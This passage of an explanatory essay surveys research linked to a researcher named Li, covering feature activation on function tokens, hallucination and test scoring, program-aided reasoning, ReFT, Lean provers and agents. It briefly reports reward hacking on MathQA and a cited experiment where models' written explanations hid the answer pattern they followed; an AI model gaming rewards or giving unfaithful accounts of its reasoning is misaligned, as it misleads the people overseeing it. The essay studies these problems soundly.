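The vector y is the activity at one token, each f is a feature, and most of the weights c are zero. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper records which tokens activated which features when about five million tokens of text were run through Google's Gemma2-9B, using a list of about a million possible features. In a middle layer, the ten most frequent tokens together activated 76% of the features that appeared at all, and the full stop alone activated 51%.

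Frequency could explain much of this striking result. The full stop occurs perhaps 100,000 times in a sample of that size, in every sort of context, while most content words occur a few times. A fairer test would compare tokens over equal numbers of occurrences, but the paper doesn't report one. It also defines function tokens crudely, as the 122 most frequent tokens, which make up 40% of the text. The list therefore includes "people", "time" and the digits "201", presumably from dates.

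In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues switched on features inside the model at the last token of the prompt, a line break. Asked where Mount Fuji is, the model normally answers "Japan". With a "speak Chinese" feature switched on, it gave the same answer in Chinese. With a "Russia" feature it answered "Russia", and with the Chinese and "UK" features together it answered "UK" in Chinese. Asked to name a university, the model with the Russia feature chose Moscow State University, so the feature stands for more than the word. This is good evidence that the features control the answer. It is weaker evidence about function tokens, because the model computes the first word of its reply at the last token of the prompt. Switching on the features at a content word in that position might work just as well.

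For the claim about training, two models were trained from scratch on 627 billion tokens, one with 1.5 billion parameters and two layers, the other with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The loss was then sorted by the kind of token the model had just read and the kind it had to predict.

| Current token → next token | Loss, 1.5 billion | Loss, 8 billion | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 12.5% |
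| Content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 16.5% |
| Function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 11.8% |
| Content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 13.7% |

Both models do worst at predicting a content token that follows a function token. The larger model's loss on this task is 4.27, equivalent to choosing among about 72 equally likely tokens, compared with about five for a function token that follows a content token. Both models also learned to predict function tokens first. After 3,000 training steps, they predicted little except words like "the" and "a". The larger model became able to use a mention of learning to read to predict what children might struggle with only much later. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found a similar order inside trained models, where function words become the top prediction in earlier layers than content words do.

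The authors conclude that a larger model mainly improves the prediction of content tokens. The absolute drops in loss support this (0.61 against about 0.25), but all four losses fell by similar proportions, and the largest proportional drop was for content tokens that follow other content tokens. A high loss also doesn't show where the learning happens, because some loss is unavoidable. Nobody can know, for example, which name will follow "I had lunch with". *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) adds that a model learns both to predict each token and to use it as context, and the loss at that position reflects only part of what the model learns from the token.

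The number of features grew during training, but they were counted only in the two-layer model. The penalty on using many features was also relaxed at each later checkpoint to keep the autoencoder's accuracy comparable. This is reasonable, but it makes the size of the increase hard to interpret.

The later paper *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that inserting commas at clause boundaries slowed the decline in a model's predictions over the next 40 to 80 tokens, while inserting comparable content tokens didn't. The benefit depended on putting the commas at the boundaries, not on how many there were, which supports the idea that function tokens matter because they mark off chunks. But when the models had to retrieve several facts from a text, the average rate of decline didn't predict how well they did, and the models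 that did well differed from the others in capacity.

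## Hallucination, reasoning and the research he called for

In January 2023, ACM asked Li which old problem in machine learning would soon see progress. He said he couldn't predict, but he hoped for the mathematical theory that deep learning lacked, partly to guide the design of new systems. He also wanted systems to be more explainable, robust, reliable and fair in their decisions, because people were increasingly using them in practice. Finally, he hoped learning would become more effective and efficient, with the brain as a source of ideas.

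He didn't mention hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or unsupported by the model's sources, although ChatGPT's users were already complaining about it. He also didn't mention logical reasoning, on which he had published the year before, or agents, which have since taken up much of his teams' time. His views on all three appear in papers he wrote with colleagues.

### Seven kinds of trustworthiness

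The paper on hallucination is a survey from August 2023 by nine ByteDance researchers. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy LLMs*, divide the ways a language model can let its users down into seven categories and 29 sub-categories:

| Category | Sub-categories |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency, miscalibration (confidence that doesn't match accuracy), sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) |
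| Safety | Violence, unlawful conduct, harm to minors, adult content, mental health issues, privacy violation |
| Fairness | Injustice, stereotypes, preference bias, unequal performance |
| Resistance to misuse | Propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering, leaking copyrighted text |
| Explainability and reasoning | Lack of interpretability, limited general reasoning, limited causal reasoning |
| Social norms | Toxicity, unawareness of emotions, cultural insensitivity |
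| Robustness | Prompt attacks, shifts in knowledge and data, effects of the model on later data, poisoned training data |

Between May and July 2023 they tested several models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight of the sub-categories, including hallucination, using automatically generated questions. In general, models with more alignment training (instruction tuning and RLHF) were more trustworthy, but the improvement varied considerably by category. One likely reason is the training data. In a public alignment dataset from Anthropic, examples about violence are extremely common, while child abuse and self-harm hardly appear.

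The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in its pretraining as well as its tuning. The authors also had to rely on the companies' accounts of how much alignment each model had received. Still, the survey gives alignment more credit than Li had given it in January. It calls alignment "the core technology behind the popularity of LLMs" and illustrates this with a request to repeat "Show more love" ten times. ChatGPT did so, whereas GPT-3 continued with what looked like instructions for a gym workout.

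Later work supports the warning about uneven effects. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Aaron Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy in models trained on general-purpose human preferences, and found that RLHF often made a model less trustworthy. After companies released new models, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) repeated earlier tests in the same seven categories and found that GPT-4 and other prominent models now met more of the criteria. The 2023 scores are therefore only of historical interest, but the categories are still in use, and the MIT AI Risk Repository featured them in February 2026.

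### Why models make things up

The survey distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a news report says that a fire injured two people and a summary says three. Extrinsic hallucination adds something that nothing in the source can confirm, such as a street name when the report gives none.

In their survey, Liu, Yao and colleagues trace hallucination to several causes: differences between the training data and the questions people ask, randomness in choosing each token, errors in encoding and decoding text, and biases from unbalanced data. They also cite research on factual errors. A model may, for instance, give Chicago as Obama's birthplace because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together. Models also do worse on facts about obscure people and things. To reduce hallucination, they recommend cleaner training data and RLHF rewards that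 favour answers faithful to the source.

This list of causes is not yet an explanation. Adam Kalai and colleagues came closer to one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), written mainly at OpenAI. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about as high as the share of them that occur exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This result is a small piece of the mathematical theory Li had hoped for. It implies that cleaning the data can't remove every error, since even perfectly accurate text mentions many facts only once.

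A model could still admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score tests for the fact that models so often guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the question states. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to score

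p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI's 2025 results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were difficult for its earlier models, show how much this matters. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. The newer one still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Hallucination remained a serious problem in 2025, at least on hard questions without a search engine, but developers had found that they could reduce it without teaching a model new facts.

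### A network that writes programs

Li's team had a more fundamental objection to the way language models reason. In *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) start from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They match System 1 with analogical reasoning and System 2 with logical reasoning, and hold that neural networks are good only at analogical reasoning. They argue that doing arithmetic inside a network, as earlier systems had tried to do, "cannot fundamentally resolve the problem". They presented the paper in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release.

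Their solution was to have a network write a short program and let ordinary software run it. One of their examples is a report of an American football game in which Kris Brown kicks field goals of 53 and 24 yards. The question is how much longer the first was.

1. Software labels every number in the text. Here 53 gets the label N9 and 24 the label N10.
2. A neural network tries to answer directly, for example by picking out words from the report.
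3. A second network writes a program, diff(N9, N10).
4. An interpreter puts the numbers back and computes 53 − 24 = 29.
5. A third network chooses between the direct answer and the program's result. It can't choose a program that failed to run.

On DROP, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, the system scored 84.0 out of 100, compared with 81.6 for a similar system without programs. On questions that needed multiplication, division or averages, the score rose from 8 to 65, though there were only 52 of them. When the team trained the neural system to write programs without running them, its score fell to 80.5, so the benefit came from executing the programs rather than learning to write them.

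A second test asked whether one statement follows from another, such as whether somebody who had 98 pennies and spent 93 now has five. Purely neural models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The new system was right 92% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the best earlier method.

These results don't show that neural networks can't do arithmetic. The team had programs for only about two fifths of DROP's training questions and trained every system on that part. When others trained a competing neural system on the full set, it scored 85.9, higher than the new system. The programs could also be wrong. When asked how many more yards of touchdown passes Drew Brees threw than Philip Rivers, the new system credited one of Rivers's passes to Brees and got 33 instead of 5. The interpreter did the calculation correctly but couldn't detect that the program misrepresented the text.

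### Learning from right answers

The team had kept its programming language simple because it had too few examples to teach a network a richer one. Language models trained on public code can write Python, so the special architecture soon became unnecessary. By January 2024, Li and another group of colleagues were training a single model to solve problems either in words or by writing Python programs.

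*ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness of instruction tuning. A school arithmetic problem can usually be solved correctly in several ways, but a training set tends to contain only one solution, and a model that imitates it learns little about the others. Their method, reinforced fine-tuning, first trains the model briefly on worked solutions. The model is then given only the questions, writes its own solutions, and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, 0.1 if it is a wrong number, and 0 if there is no number. The method keeps RLHF's penalty for drift but needs no reward model, because the answers are known.

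The main test was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with 1,319 reserved for testing. For CodeLLAMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of correct answers was:

| Training | Solutions in words | Solutions as programs |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 43.6% | 63.7% |
| Worked solutions plus the model's own correct ones | 45.1% | 68.0% |
| ReFT | 53.3% | 75.3% |

All three used the same training questions. Reinforcement learning added about 10 points for solutions in words and 12 for programs. But switching from words to programs added at least 20 points regardless of the training method, which supports the 2022 paper's argument for leaving calculation to software.

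The second row shows that training the model on its own correct solutions wasn't enough. ReFT also learns from wrong answers, which may explain its advantage. With another model, Galactica, the gap nearly disappeared for solutions written in words, where ReFT scored 48.1% and a similar form of self-training scored 47.8%.

Rewarding only the final answer also has a drawback. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, ReFT brought smaller gains for solutions written in words, and Luong and colleagues suspected reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its trainers intended. Bad reasoning can easily lead to the right letter, and the reward then reinforces it. This is also relevant to Li's wish for explainable systems. *Trustworthy LLMs* cites an experiment in which the correct option in every worked example was A. Models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their written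 explanations never mentioned the pattern.

The general approach proved very successful. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats ReFT as an established technique. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a much larger model that it trained with rewards for correct answers and no worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Neither Li's team nor DeepSeek added a separate logical component to the model, so these results are strong evidence against the 2022 view that neural networks are good only at analogy.

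### Does reasoning need a checker?

By late 2026 AI models were proving major open theorems, a far harder test of reasoning than school arithmetic. About 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

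One could read this as a defeat for the neural-symbolic programme, since a neural network found the proofs, or as a success, since a symbolic system guarantees that they are right. One of Li's own projects, on which he is one of three corresponding authors, supports both readings. In *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built Delta Prover, which combines Lean with Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team didn't train Gemini further, although models of that generation wrote Lean poorly and often produced code for an outdated version.

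Delta Prover first prompts the model for a complete proof. If Lean rejects it, the model receives the error message, along with any relevant theorems from Lean's library, and tries again. If repeated repairs fail, the model drafts a plan in ordinary language and turns it into a formal sketch with gaps. Each gap becomes a smaller problem that goes through the same cycle of attempts and repairs. If some remain unsolved, the model receives those problems and writes a new sketch. Once every gap is filled, software assembles the pieces into one proof for Lean to check.

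A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a proof has five parts and the model gets each part right one time in five. It will get a complete proof right about once in 3,125 attempts. If Lean checks the parts separately, the model needs about five attempts at each, or 25 in total. In practice the gain depends on dividing the problem well, which is why Delta Prover revises its sketches.

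Delta Prover solved a then-record 95.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition and textbook problems written in Lean. It solved 85% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also made better use of extra attempts than the usual method of sampling many independent proofs, which doesn't use the mistakes in one proof to improve another.

The model does most of the reasoning here. It chooses the plan, divides the problem and decides how to respond to an error. Lean contributes some steps through commands that can finish a stretch of algebra or integer arithmetic automatically. But Lean had been available for years, and results like these became possible because language models improved. More than half of OpenAI's papers came without proof code, which also suggests that the model does most of the reasoning. The model may still have depended on checkers,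 though, because a developer can also use one during training to decide which proofs to reward. ReFT does a very simple version of this by comparing final answers.

The 2022 paper was therefore wrong about what neural networks could learn but right about the value of a separate system that checks or calculates. Even a model that rarely gets a step wrong will make a mistake in many long proofs. A reader can't tell which proofs are sound without checking them, and Lean does this reliably. But its guarantee covers only the formal statement. Zhou and colleagues warn the model about hidden assumptions and misplaced quantifiers, such as confusing "every number has a larger one" with "one number is larger than every other". If the formal statement contained such a mistake, the result would be a valid proof of the wrong theorem, much as the football program correctly added up the wrong passes.

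### From models to agents

Delta Prover is an agent, a system in which a model takes actions, uses tools and reacts to the results. Li wrote about agents in a 2026 article, *General Framework of AI Agents*, and his teams have been building them since at least 2024. That year Peiyuan Feng and six colleagues, including Li, published AGILE, an agent that consists mainly of a language model, a memory, a set of tools and access to human experts. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to decide when to answer, when to search and when to ask an expert, with a penalty for each request to the expert. AGILE did better than agents built on GPT-4 on questions about products in an online shop. Asking an expert is another way to avoid guessing and still give the user an answer, but it requires paying the expert.

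ByteDance Seed's *Responsible AI* page describes PaSa, an agent that looks for academic papers by running searches, reading the results and following up promising references. The team trained the whole sequence with reinforcement learning, and the page reports that PaSa outperformed several widely used search tools.

Li's robotics team was working on a related problem before ChatGPT's success. It won a 2022 competition in which a simulated robot has to find an object in a building it has never seen. Robix, from 2025, brings a language model into this work. The multimodal model looks at a scene, talks to the user and plans what to do, for example when clearing a table. It sends short commands to a separate controller that moves the robot, and it can change its plan if the user interrupts. Its training follows the usual sequence of pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning. The last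 stage partly rewards consistency between the model's written reasoning and its next action, because a robot might otherwise reason that a cup is still in use and then clear it away.

An agent that works for days also has to remember what happened. A home robot could record everything its cameras see, but most of that would be useless later. ByteDance Seed's *Task-Focused Memorization for Multimodal Agents*, from May 2026, therefore treats choosing what to memorise as the main difficulty.
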